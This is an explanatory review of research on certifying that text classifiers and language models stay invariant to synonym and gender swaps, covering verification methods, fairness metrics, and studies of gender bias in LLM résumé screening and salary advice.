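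A more basic objection is that the embeddings largely determine the result before the proof begins. If two words have nearly the same embedding, almost any network will treat them alike, so the proof confirms what the preparation was designed to achieve. Chen and colleagues would accept much of this, since they present the preparation as part of the method. They also point out that the boxes don't include arbitrary words. "Woman" and "ocean", for instance, are 0.136 apart by the measure used in the check, more than a hundred times the largest radius.

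The proof is still useful because placing related words close together does not guarantee that they produce the same prediction. A network can magnify a small difference, especially when a prediction is near the threshold, and sentence 45 shows that the margin for error can be small. The preparation also seems to have limits. Chen and colleagues found that training hardly brought related words closer than 0.0002. Moving unrelated words further apart often enlarged the provable radius, but beyond a certain point it stopped helping and sometimes reduced the radius.

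### Removing sex from the inputs

A simpler way to stop a model from using someone's sex is to delete it from the sentence, which Chen and colleagues also tried. The man's and the woman's descriptions then no longer differ in that respect, so no proof is needed.

| Model | Accuracy without gender terms | Accuracy with gender terms | Fairness score with gender terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 blocks | 82% | 88% | 90% |
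| 10 blocks | 83% | 88% | 12% |

On these figures, merging the embeddings looks better than deleting the words, because it keeps five or six more points of accuracy, but the source of the extra accuracy is unclear. The 8-block model can hardly be using the person's sex, since the certificates rule out any effect in 90% of the tested sentences. Chen and colleagues may have deleted "Husband" and "Wife" along with "male" and "female". "Husband" and "Wife" also show that a person is married, which helps predict income. Merged embeddings still show that someone is a spouse, but make it hard to distinguish a husband from a wife. The gap could also come from differences between training runs.

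A well-known weakness of deleting the sex field is that the remaining attributes can reveal a person's sex or stand in for it. If "Husband" remains, for example, the model can still recognise most married men. Merging "Husband" with "Wife" removes that clue but leaves occupation, working hours and marital status, all of which can differ between men and women.

Suppose a model ignores gender words and predicts a high income only for managers who work more than 45 hours a week. If 20% of men and 8% of women fit that description (invented figures), the model predicts high incomes for men two and a half times as often as for women. Its fairness score would still be 100%, because changing "male" to "female" never alters the prediction. A model that made the same prediction for everyone would also score 100%.

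The fairness score does not measure the two criteria that Ding and colleagues use, both of which compare groups. Demographic parity requires the model to predict high incomes equally often for each group. Equal opportunity requires it to recognise the same share of each group's actual high earners. The manager model fails the first and could fail the second, depending on who actually earns more than $50,000.

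Whether the manager model is unfair depends on how it is used. It may describe 1994 incomes accurately, but an employer who used it to set pay would reproduce the old gender pay gap without using the word "female". A certificate that gender words don't change the result doesn't establish which attributes the employer may take into account.

The $50,000 threshold also affects what the data can show. Ding and colleagues found that a standard logistic regression correctly classified 85% of people in Adult but 92.7% of women, because so few women earned more than the threshold. When they moved it to around $25,000, close to the median income, enforcing either of the two group criteria reduced accuracy considerably more. They conclude that the usual threshold often understates the problem. A model's predictions might therefore seem not to depend on sex at $50,000 but do so at $25,000, where sex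 could change many more of them.

### Toxic words and their neighbours

Chen and colleagues applied the same method to toxicity with a 3-block model. They describe its data as Jigsaw comments, but the reference they cite and the three original labels belong to the tweets that ToxicTrap also attacked. The model was 95% accurate, but labelling every text toxic would have been about 83% accurate if the test data had the same mix of labels as the full set of tweets.

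The fairness score, which here measures resistance to changes of toxic words, was 50%. As in the salary test, the related words are the 50 nearest neighbours, here of common toxic terms, but they are much more spread out. For exactly half of the published radii to pass, δ must have been about 0.0045, or 15 times the distance in the salary test. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger distances to noisier word lists.

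Many of these neighbours aren't synonyms. The paper lists the 50 nearest to one common insult for women: 26 word fragments, 17 whole words or short letter groups, 6 punctuation marks and the marker that fills the empty space after a short text. The words include a few swear words, but also "shy", "pack" and "pick". Chen and colleagues inspected the list and concluded that most entries were related to toxicity. That is defensible for some of the fragments, because the tokenizer cuts disguised swear words into pieces and the preparation moved those pieces closer together. But the same pieces, such as "er" and "s", also occur at the end of many harmless words.

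In the salary test, irrelevant neighbours only made certificates harder to obtain. For tweets, they also lead to certificates that guarantee undesirable behaviour. The exclamation mark is 0.0042 from the insult, which is within the radius of every certified text. If a certified harmless tweet contains an exclamation mark, the model provably still labels the tweet harmless when the insult replaces that mark. A certified toxic tweet also keeps its label when an exclamation mark replaces the insult, even if the insult was its only toxic word.

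The certificates are more convincing for some disguised spellings. Chen and colleagues describe a user who changes "arse" to "azzhole" to get past a filter. The two spellings are 0.0023 apart, and 47 of the 50 texts have a larger radius. However, this distance comes from averaging the pieces of each word. If the classifier processes the pieces separately, "azzhole" takes up more positions than "arse", and boxes around the existing pieces can't cover the change.

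In a separate test, Chen and colleagues trained a 3-block model with extra copies of the texts, in which each non-numeric word had an 80% chance of being replaced by a WordNet synonym. Adding these copies raised the fairness score from 0% to 44%, while accuracy stayed at 91%. The random swaps presumably taught the model to rely less on any single word, which enlarges the radius that a verifier can prove.

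The 44% score improves only on the model that scored 0%. Chen and colleagues list no synonym-swapped copies of the texts for the toxicity model that scored 50%. Its listed settings differ mainly in the margin used in contrastive training, which was 0.5 instead of the other two models' 0.3. A small change in how the embeddings are spread out may therefore matter as much as the extra training data, and separating the two effects from chance would take several training runs of each version.

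### Proofs for larger models

Chen and colleagues left out BERT because verifying it was impractical. They defend the small toxicity model differently, arguing that explicit words make toxicity easy to recognise and that models with more blocks overfit the training data. That may be true of these tweets, most of which contain a word from a list of hate-speech terms, but much less so of abuse that avoids such words.

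They also stress that their framework doesn't depend on zonotopes, so better verifiers could extend it to larger models. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) address one of the main obstacles, the products inside attention. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, an earlier method uses x as an upper limit for xy. When x is 0.9 and y is 0.1, this gives a limit of 0.9, although the product is 0.09. The product is also at most y, which gives a limit of 0.1. Liu and colleagues combine the two limits in a form that existing verifiers can process efficiently. Their method proved larger radii in most of their 1,400 tests, so some earlier failures came from the verifier, not the model. The tests covered only small transformers and TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification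 as still at a very early stage.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to the whole of GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters. But in one setting, an attack changed the output for two inputs that the method had certified. This is more serious than failing to find a proof, which only makes a verifier incomplete, because a verifier that certifies something false is unsound and its other certificates lose much of their value.

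Two of the researchers behind the salary study, Ladner and Althoff (2026), have since changed how they describe the set of allowed words. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the equal-sized box around every word with the smallest convex shape that contains the embeddings of that word's synonyms. For "male" and "female", this would be the line between the two points. Because the shape is fitted to each word's synonyms, the method doesn't need embeddings in which all related words are equally close. Ladner and Althoff still had to check GPT-2 one layer at a time, because verifiers can't yet handle the full model.

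A better verifier can't certify a model whose answer actually changes. Ladner and Althoff report that replacing a single word with a WordNet synonym changed the underlying model's next-word prediction in 21% of cases. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next words, so its top choice changes more easily than a classifier's choice between two labels. Some of the synonyms will also have had the wrong meaning for the sentence. But where a valid synonym changes the answer, the only remedy is to change the model, as Chen and colleagues did when they rebuilt the embeddings.

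## Whether training against synonym swaps also reduces bias

Training a classifier to treat "foolish" and "silly" alike might also make it treat "he" and "she" alike, since in both cases its answer should stay the same when one word replaces the other. Pruksachatkun, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, tested this on toxicity and occupation classifiers. Compared with ordinary training, synonym training reduced their measure of bias by 48% and 64% on toxicity, but only by 3% and 9% on occupation. Part of the reduction on toxicity may arise simply because the models flag fewer comments.

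The study used two certified training methods. One passes intervals through the network, and the other takes a vote over random versions of the text.

### Intervals around synonyms

Jia and colleagues enclose each word's embedding in the smallest box that also contains the embeddings of all its allowed replacements. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "film" at (0.2, 0.5) and its only replacement, "movie", at (0.4, 0.1). The box would then run from 0.2 to 0.4 for the first number and from 0.1 to 0.5 for the second. A layer that adds the two numbers would output 0.7 for "film" and 0.5 for "movie", but the interval for the sum runs from 0.3 to 0.9. Each later layer computes its lowest and highest possible outputs from the intervals before it. The label is certified if every value in the final interval gives that same label.

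These intervals are cruder than the zonotopes in the salary study, but very fast. Certifying 1,000 film reviews took five seconds, while an evolutionary attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

With ordinary training, the intervals are too wide to prove much: Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of IMDB reviews for a convolutional network. They therefore included the intervals in the training, which tries to reduce

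(1 − κ) × L + κ × L_max,

where L is the usual loss, L_max is an upper limit on the loss over all allowed versions, and κ sets the balance. The certified share rose to 74.2%. The evolutionary attack left accuracy at 75.0%, so a better proof could have added very little. Training on random synonym swaps instead left accuracy under attack at 35.2%. The guarantee had a price, because accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

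Jia and colleagues also considered giving all synonyms the same embedding, much as Chen and colleagues nearly did for "male" and "female". This fails for general vocabulary because synonyms form chains. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 would have been in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Intervals also widen from layer to layer. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), they become too loose to use with BERT.

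### Votes over random replacements

SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, works with BERT because it uses only the model's outputs. It creates many versions of a text by replacing each word with a random member of that word's replacement set, classifies them all, and picks the most common label.

If an attacker changes "film" to "movie", SAFER draws from the replacement set of "movie" instead. The two sets share most of their members, so the votes can't change much. Let qᵢ be the smallest share of its set that word i has in common with any of its synonyms. If the attacker can change R words, no label's share of the vote can move by more than

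Q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R,

using the R words with the least overlap. The label is certified if its lead over the runner-up is greater than 2Q.

Suppose three words can change, with overlaps of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. Q is then about 0.23. If 85% of the versions receive the label "toxic" and 15% "harmless", the lead of 0.70 exceeds 2Q, which is 0.46, and the label is certified. With overlaps of 0.8 each, 2Q would be 0.98 and the label would not be certified. SAFER estimates the percentages from a sample of versions, so its certificates hold with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

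Ye and colleagues certified correct labels for 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT. In the same setting, TextFooler reduced an ordinary BERT's accuracy to 20.1%.

Using a convolutional network, Ye and colleagues certified 81.16% of reviews with replacement sets of up to 100 words, compared with 65.58% with up to 20 words and 65.13% with up to 1,000. Accuracy on unaltered reviews also fell from 88.09% with the 100-word limit to 67.54% with the 1,000-word limit. Their method, SAFER, builds the sets by following chains of synonyms, so large sets include words with other meanings.

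By contrast, if a word and everything linked to it number fewer than 100, they all share one replacement set, so the vote can't depend on which of them the writer chose. The guarantee is then true by construction, and its value depends on the quality of the synonym list.

### Adding limits on curvature

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, train networks to have gentle slopes and little curvature, so that a small change in an embedding produces a small change in the output. If replacing words changes the input numbers by δ, the output F changes by at most

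Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|,

where M limits the slopes and T limits how fast the slopes change. An earlier method by two of the same researchers limited only the slopes.

The curvature term may help training, but it doesn't strengthen the proof. M already bounds the slope everywhere in the permitted region, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself as long as the region includes the straight line between the two inputs. Adding a second positive term only loosens the bound.

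The 90.7% reported as "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo questions is a convolutional network's accuracy under one attack, so it isn't a certified figure either. It was measured on 1,000 texts that the network had classified correctly before the attack. On all unaltered texts, the network's accuracy was 63.3%, down from 72.6% with ordinary training.

The comparison with other defences may also be uneven. Every other method in the table scores lower under attack than on unaltered text, which suggests that their scores are measured on all texts. For example, the interval method's 76.0% on IMDB under the evolutionary attack is close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured on all texts. Measured the same way, S-GBT's 90.7% would become about 57%, below the 67.3% of the earlier slope method. Bouri and colleagues derived their limits only for LSTMs and convolutional networks, so the method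 doesn't extend the guarantees to transformers.

### Equal error rates

Pruksachatkun and colleagues trained convolutional networks with interval bound propagation and BERT with SAFER. Their first task used about 1.8 million Jigsaw comments, some of which mentioned a gender or sexual orientation. In the second, the models had to identify people's occupations from about 270,000 online biographies of men and women.

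They used two definitions of fairness. Let Y be the correct answer, Ŷ the model's answer and A the group. Equality of odds requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for both y = 0 and y = 1,

so the model must catch the same share of toxic comments about each group and wrongly flag the same share of harmless ones. Equality of opportunity requires this only for y = 1. They chose it for occupations because a job site should recognise nurses or surgeons equally well whether they are men or women.

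The bias score adds up how far each group's rate is from the overall rate, as Dixon and colleagues did for identity terms, so a lower score is fairer. It uses the rates of false alarms and correct detections for toxicity, but only the rate of correct detections for occupations.

The table includes three methods designed to reduce bias. Instance weighting counts some training texts more than others to weaken the link between identity words and labels. Debiasing the embeddings removes the difference between male and female words. Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier against a second network trained to predict the group.

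| Model and training | Toxicity: bias | Toxicity: AUC | Occupation: bias | Occupation: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.508 | 0.957 | 0.131 | 78.7% |
| with intervals | 0.184 | 0.913 | 0.127 | 74.3% |
| with intervals and gender pairs | 0.237 | 0.947 | 0.104 | 74.9% |
| with instance weighting | 0.505 | 0.955 | 0.118 | 75.5% |
| with debiased embeddings | 0.525 | 0.951 | 0.106 | 76.7% |
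| with adversarial debiasing | 0.491 | 0.955 | 0.114 | 77.3% |
| with intervals and instance weighting | 0.165 | 0.889 | 0.113 | 73.2% |
| with intervals and debiased embeddings | 0.459 | 0.923 | 0.101 | 73.5% |
| with intervals and adversarial debiasing | 0.473 | 0.920 | 0.112 | 72.5% |
| BERT | 0.553 | 0.914 | 0.148 | 79.6% |
| with SAFER | 0.286 | 0.918 | 0.134 | 74.4% |
| with SAFER and gender pairs | 0.347 | 0.968 | 0.097 | 76.1% |

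Pruksachatkun and colleagues write that interval training beat the three bias-reduction methods on both tasks, but their figures support this only for toxicity. On the occupation task, interval training alone (0.127) did worse than all three methods.

They also conclude that combining the two kinds of training improves fairness. Each combination beat the same bias-reduction method alone. But on toxicity, adding a bias-reduction method to interval training removed most of its benefit, raising the bias score from 0.184 to 0.459 with debiased embeddings and 0.473 with adversarial debiasing.

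### Fewer mistakes or fewer flags

Interval training reduced the false-alarm part of the toxicity score from 0.197 to 0.005, so every group's false-alarm rate must have been within half a percentage point of the overall rate. The network may have learned to treat the groups alike, or it may have almost stopped flagging comments. Pruksachatkun and colleagues point out that a model that detects no toxic comments gets a perfect score for equal detection, but they don't publish the rates for each group.

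Other figures fit the second explanation. The AUC fell, so the network became worse at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones. Its certified accuracy of 93.4% is less impressive than it sounds because toxic comments are rare in this kind of data. In the Jigsaw test set that Bespalov and colleagues used, a model that labelled every comment harmless would have been right about 95% of the time, and no synonym swap could have changed its answers.

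Pruksachatkun and colleagues also checked directly whether the models relied less on gender words. They used LIME, which estimates which words influenced a prediction, to count gender words among the five most influential words in each comment. The count fell from 37 to 23 with interval training and from 69 to 37 with SAFER. For the convolutional network, they included only comments that the model wrongly flagged after ordinary training but not after interval training, and this selection made some improvement likely.

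### Which words are on the list

The synonym lists allowed "girls" and "women" as replacements for "girl", but not "boy", so any effect on gender bias was incidental. It may have arisen because a network that relies less on single words also relies less on "girl".

As expected, adding pairs such as "he" and "she" reduced bias further on occupations, lowering the score from 0.127 to 0.104 with intervals and from 0.134 to 0.097 with SAFER. On toxicity, it made the score worse with both methods. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest this is because the pairs cover only men and women, while the toxicity score also covers transgender, gay and bisexual people, among others.

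This explains why the pairs might not have helped, but not why they did harm. Adding the pairs also raised the AUC and lowered certified accuracy with both methods. The networks may have gone back to flagging more comments, which would again expose differences between groups.

### Training on identity swaps directly

Garg and colleagues trained toxicity models on identity terms instead of synonyms. They used about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and compared three methods. Blindness replaces every listed identity term with the same marker. Augmentation adds copies of the comments with other identity terms and the original labels. Logit pairing adds a penalty to the training whenever a comment x and its swapped version x′ receive different scores:

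loss + λ × |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where g is the score before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability.

The table gives each model's toxicity score for the sentence "Some people are …" with four different endings.

| Training | "gay" | "straight" | "Muslim" | "Christian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
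| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness treats the first three sentences alike but flags all of them at a threshold of 0.5. On real harmless comments, the average gap between swapped versions fell from 0.140 to 0.127 with augmentation and to 0.002 with logit pairing. All the methods ranked comments by toxicity about equally well overall.

Logit pairing helped little with identity terms left out of training, such as "Christian", reducing the gap only from 0.091 to 0.076. If training on some identity terms helps so little with others, training on synonym lists that contain no identity swaps is unlikely to remove the bias reliably.

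Logit pairing also equalised scores that should differ. Garg and colleagues tried to preserve the differences in cases such as "That's so gay" by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where an identity term is less likely to affect whether the comment is toxic. But the gap in toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The training had moved the identity terms' embeddings close together, and a network uses the same embeddings in every comment.

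The strongest version missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinarily trained model caught, and caught 20 that the ordinarily trained model missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 misses depended on which group the comment named and that the other 56 did not.

### Single texts and group averages

Giving a comment the same score when the group it names is swapped doesn't guarantee equal error rates, because people write different things about different groups. Suppose comments mention Christians mainly in discussions of church services and Muslims mainly in discussions of immigration. A model could give the same score after every swap and still misjudge more comments about Muslims because it handles immigration badly. A model could also judge all the real comments correctly but fail on swapped ones that nobody writes.

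Logit pairing shows part of this conflict. In Garg and colleagues' test, it halved the average difference between groups in how often the model recognised harmless comments, from 0.084 to 0.041. But the difference in how often the model caught toxic comments grew from 0.082 to 0.112.

Training on swaps can also reduce bias on harmless texts while increasing it on toxic ones. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) trained a Dutch version of BERT on comments with swapped identity terms and tested it on short phrases such as "hug [identity term]" and "destroy [identity term]". The gap between swapped versions of harmless phrases fell from 0.36 to nearly zero, but for toxic phrases it grew from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32. A summary measure of unequal odds still improved, from 0.53 to 0.11 with the best method.

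Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps caused the problem. For example, a language model changed a Dutch idiom for discrediting someone, literally "to make someone black", into the meaningless "to make someone white". Another likely cause is that the retrained models recognised only about 80% of offensive comments, down from 91%. When a model misses more toxic phrases, its miss rate can differ more between groups.

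### Sentences just outside the test set

A certificate covers one text and its allowed replacements, but not slightly different texts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, looked for failures in those texts. They first changed up to six words of a film-review sentence, using a language model to keep it natural but without preserving its meaning. They then replaced one word with a synonym and checked whether the label changed.

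One original sentence called a film "a charming and sometimes affecting journey", and the classifier rated it positive whether it contained "sometimes" or "often". After the first step changed "affecting" to "painful", the classifier rated the sentence negative with "sometimes" and positive with "often".

For convolutional networks and transformers, including versions trained to resist synonym swaps, the search found such a failure near 96.0% to 99.8% of the test sentences. The rate was 96.0% for the convolutional network trained with Jia and colleagues' method, although the evolutionary attack had succeeded on only 23% of the original sentences. The rates were lower for two other interval-trained models, an LSTM (77.5%) and a model that averages word embeddings (88.4%). The first step of the search changed fewer than two words on average.

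These rates don't mean that almost every text is at risk, because the first step is designed to move a sentence towards the threshold, where even a tiny difference between two synonyms changes the label, as with "foolish" and "silly" in the invented classifier. In the example above, the classifier was only 59% and 56% confident. For the robustly trained models, random word changes exposed a failure near only 15% to 25% of sentences.

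Readers also judged that the synonym swap preserved the sentiment in only 71% of the altered sentences, compared with 85% of the originals. This measure is strict because it counts two sentences as different even if readers found both neutral.

The method is more informative about bias, which Zhang and colleagues measured by averaging results instead of looking for a single failure. They took 34 cases in which swapping a male word for a female one had almost no effect on an LSTM's score, and generated 2.3 million variations. Across these, most female words made the predicted sentiment more positive. Adding gender-swapped copies to the training data reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, since all 141,780 variations for "actor" and "actress" came from two sentences.

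In tests on other identity words, changing "gay" to "straight" made the predicted sentiment more negative, the reverse of the bias in toxicity classifiers. The cause was the phrase "straight to video", a common insult in film reviews. Of the training examples that contained "straight", 71 were negative and 18 positive. So the difference came from the word having two senses, which also produces false synonyms, and not necessarily from bias against a group.

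### Larger language models

Newer studies of language models mostly test or train on identity swaps, so they give only indirect evidence about synonym training. In *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), replacing descriptive words with synonyms, such as "poor" with "bad", caused no failures in sentiment classification, but gendered changes sometimes altered the label. A model can therefore handle common synonyms well and still be sensitive to gender.

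*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) swapped the identities of the people telling and hearing a joke. Leading proprietary models consistently varied with these identities in when they refused and what intentions they attributed to the speaker. Some of these differences may be reasonable, because a joke that disparages a group can mean something different when a member of that group tells it. The study also used jokes unrelated to identity, and this reason doesn't apply to them.

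Guarantees for such models are weaker than certificates. *COFT* (2026) limits the influence of sensitive attributes without retraining by adjusting how a language model chooses each word piece. Its statistical guarantee holds on average over similar texts, so it doesn't rule out a failure on a particular text.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how training affects bias in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They started from a version trained only on conversations that didn't mention people, then applied reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores the answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The answers became more helpful, but the model's yes-or-no decisions depended more on race and gender than before. One reason was that the reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the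 prompt described a white or male person.

Researchers tested four remedies on pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. One, which resembles logit pairing, penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities for the two prompts. It did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, but the model still inserted remarks about race or gender into longer answers. The best remedy compared the average rewards of the two sets of answers. To keep the reward model's own bias out of the comparison, it first swapped the group words in one set so that both could be scored under the same prompt. All four remedies slowed the growth of bias, but none brought it back to its starting level.

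Demir and colleagues also labelled each pair of prompts by whether race or gender should affect the answer. When they trained on both kinds of pairs but applied the remedies only to those that called for equal treatment, the answers to the other pairs did not get worse. Garg and colleagues tried a similar separation in 2018 and failed, but they used a comment's toxicity as a rough substitute for judging each pair.

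## Résumés with the same qualifications in different words

A recruiter can give a general language model a résumé and ask what the person should earn or whether to invite them to an interview, without first fine-tuning the model on labelled examples. Chen, Ladner and colleagues did fine-tune on labelled examples for their predictions from census data.

The changes in wording are also closer to those that real applicants make. One applicant may write "technical lead" where another writes "people manager", and some use bullet points or ask a chatbot to polish the text, but they aren't searching for words that change the classifier's decision. Researchers still have to write the matched versions themselves, because two real applicants never have exactly the same qualifications.

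### Twelve versions of one résumé

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six racial or ethnic groups. All twelve listed the same jobs, schooling and skills. They differed in the name and title, the pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and a few descriptors. Men and women in the same group had the same clause, so it can't explain a gap between them.

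In one pair, Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her) is an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him) is a "technical" professional and a "technical lead".

Five models read every version: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. Each model played both a regular recruiter, who works under time pressure and has no training in avoiding bias, and a senior HR expert, who has fairness training and a standard method for setting pay. The table shows how much higher the average salary estimate was for the male version, in dollars and as a percentage of the average for the female version.

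| Model | Regular recruiter | Senior HR expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $1,130 (1.4%) | $829 (1.0%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | $899 (1.2%) | $756 (1.0%) |
| DeepSeek | $1,924 (2.3%) | $1,763 (2.0%) |
| Llama | $2,082 (2.2%) | $2,715 (2.8%) |
| Mistral | $2,088 (2.1%) | $2,301 (2.6%) |

The male version averaged 0.98% to 2.82% higher in all ten pairs of model and role. It also averaged higher within each racial or ethnic group, but those results aren't independent evidence, because every group received the same gendered descriptors.

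These averages are a poor guide to any one résumé. The average gap was only 0.12 to 0.37 times the standard deviation of the gaps for individual résumés. If those gaps followed a bell curve, the male version would come out ahead for about 55% to 64% of résumés.

Giving the model a fairness-trained role narrowed the gap significantly only for GPT-3.5, by $321. The role had a larger effect on overall pay, raising it by 7.2% with Llama and lowering it by 9.4% with Mistral, although some of Mistral's answers came from a later run with a different setup.

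### Names and pronouns apart from descriptors

The male and female versions differ in both identity and descriptors, so the main experiment can't show which of them raised the estimate. Keita and colleagues therefore took 300 of the résumés and also made mixed versions, such as a woman's name with the male-coded descriptors. Let S(M, f) be the estimate for a man's name, title and pronouns with female-coded descriptors, and so on for the other three combinations. The two effects are

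identity = ½[S(M, f) − S(F, f)] + ½[S(M, m) − S(F, m)]

descriptors = ½[S(F, m) − S(F, f)] + ½[S(M, m) − S(M, f)].

In an invented example, the estimates are $80,000 for the original female version, $81,000 with only the identity changed, $81,400 with only the descriptors changed, and $82,000 for the original male version. Changing the identity adds $1,000 with one set of descriptors and $600 with the other, an average of $800. Changing the descriptors adds an average of $1,200. These two averages always add up to the full gap, which is $2,000 here.

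The table shows the real results as percentages of the average for the original female versions. OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 by then, so the experiment covered four models. An asterisk marks an effect that was not statistically significant.

| Model and role | Identity | Descriptors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41* | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
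| Llama, recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HR expert | −0.19* | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek, HR expert | +0.45* | +1.51 | +1.96 |
| Llama, HR expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, HR expert | +0.47* | +2.85 | +3.32 |

Male-coded descriptors raised the estimate in all eight cases. A male identity clearly raised it in four, and in the other four its effect was small or negative. Keita and colleagues conclude that identity accounts for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap where its effect is significant, a range that excludes those other four cases. Averaged over all eight, identity contributes about 0.8 percentage points and descriptors about 1.8, so identity accounts for around 30% of the gap.

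The models also wrote a short recommendation for each candidate, and these followed the descriptors even more closely. In the main experiment, recommendations for the female versions contained a larger share of warm adjectives, and those for the male versions a larger share of assertive ones. Much of this difference came from the models repeating adjectives in the résumés. Keita and colleagues removed every adjective that appeared in only one of the two résumés from both recommendations. In the recruiter role, the difference in warm adjectives then almost disappeared for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral, but 70% of it remained for DeepSeek.

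### Advice on what salary to ask for

Job applicants also use language models for tasks such as preparing for a salary negotiation. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) used 6,000 open-ended requests for such advice, varying the user's gender, age and occupation. The recommended salary was $2,408 higher on average when the user was explicitly a man. The requests were otherwise equivalent, so descriptors can't explain this gap.

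A second experiment indicated gender through first names and pronouns instead of stating it directly, with 20,000 requests to each of four models. All four recommended more for men, and the gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average gap was $5,820, but Born and colleagues warn against relying on it because it depends on how much weight each model gets. If all four models count equally, the average without Claude is about $2,500.

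When recommending priorities, the models also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men, although no user had mentioned a family. The differences closely matched 500 American adults' ratings of how typical the same terms were of a caregiver or a breadwinner.

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked four older models a similar question. In each prompt, a user stated a characteristic, such as being female or a refugee, and asked what salary to request for a job in Denver. Each model answered every version 30 times, so the researchers could compare the gaps between versions with the model's ordinary variation. They report that the models often recommended substantially lower salaries for women than for men.

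Their summary figure is that 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%) showed a significant difference. Only 40 of the 400 compared men with women, while 240 compared ethnic groups and 120 compared expatriates, migrants and refugees. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 20 significant results.

The model may recommend a lower salary for a woman because it is predicting what women in such jobs earn or can get, not necessarily because it rates their work lower. A woman who follows the advice would still open the negotiation with a lower figure than an equally qualified man.

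### Rewording the whole résumé

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, left gender out and changed only the presentation. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each. Every candidate had a résumé in bullet points and four other versions:

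- a wordier one that repeated the same facts;
- one in paragraphs;
- one in polished, AI-style prose;
- one with the layout errors that software can introduce when it extracts text from a file.

An automatic check rejected versions that lost a required fact or added a skill, and 505 of the 510 résumés passed.

Six small open models scored each résumé separately. For candidates i and j with scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the decision is

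D(i, j) = sign(sᵢ − sⱼ),

which is positive if i wins, negative if j wins and zero if they tie. A flip occurs when D changes after both résumés switch to the same new form. The flip rates ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%. Chen and Xiao break them down by type of rewording for one model, Qwen2.5-7B: 47.2% for layout errors, 40.4% for polished prose, 38.0% for paragraphs and 25.2% for wordiness.

Two keyword-matching programs flipped only 4.0% and 5.2% of decisions, largely because the reworded résumés kept many of the key phrases. But they scored the stronger candidate higher in fewer than half of the pairs. The most accurate language model, Llama 3.1 8B, did so in 78.1% of pairs but flipped 29.6% of decisions.

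Chen and Xiao describe flips as reversed decisions, but their formula also counts a change from a tie to a narrow win. The six candidates for each occupation form 15 pairs, and in three of these pairs the two candidates are equally qualified. A good screener should give such candidates nearly the same score, so even a tiny change in score can count as a flip.

A larger problem is that Chen and Xiao don't report how often the decision changes when a model scores the same two résumés twice, so readers can't tell how many of the changed decisions come from the wording. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran a similar control for guard models and found that, for one guard, variation between repeated runs accounted for most of the changed verdicts.

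Data from another study show how much repetition could matter. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had nine larger models score every application four times on a ten-point scale. The standard deviation across the four runs averaged at most half a point. If two candidates' average scores differ by Δ and each score varies with a standard deviation of σ, the better candidate wins a single run with probability

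p = Φ(Δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two identical runs then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If Δ and σ are both half a point, that is 36%, about as high as the flip rates in Chen and Xiao's test. If the candidates are two points apart, it is below 1%. Randomness could therefore explain many flips between close candidates but hardly any between a qualified and an underqualified one. If the models always gave their most likely answer, it would explain almost none.

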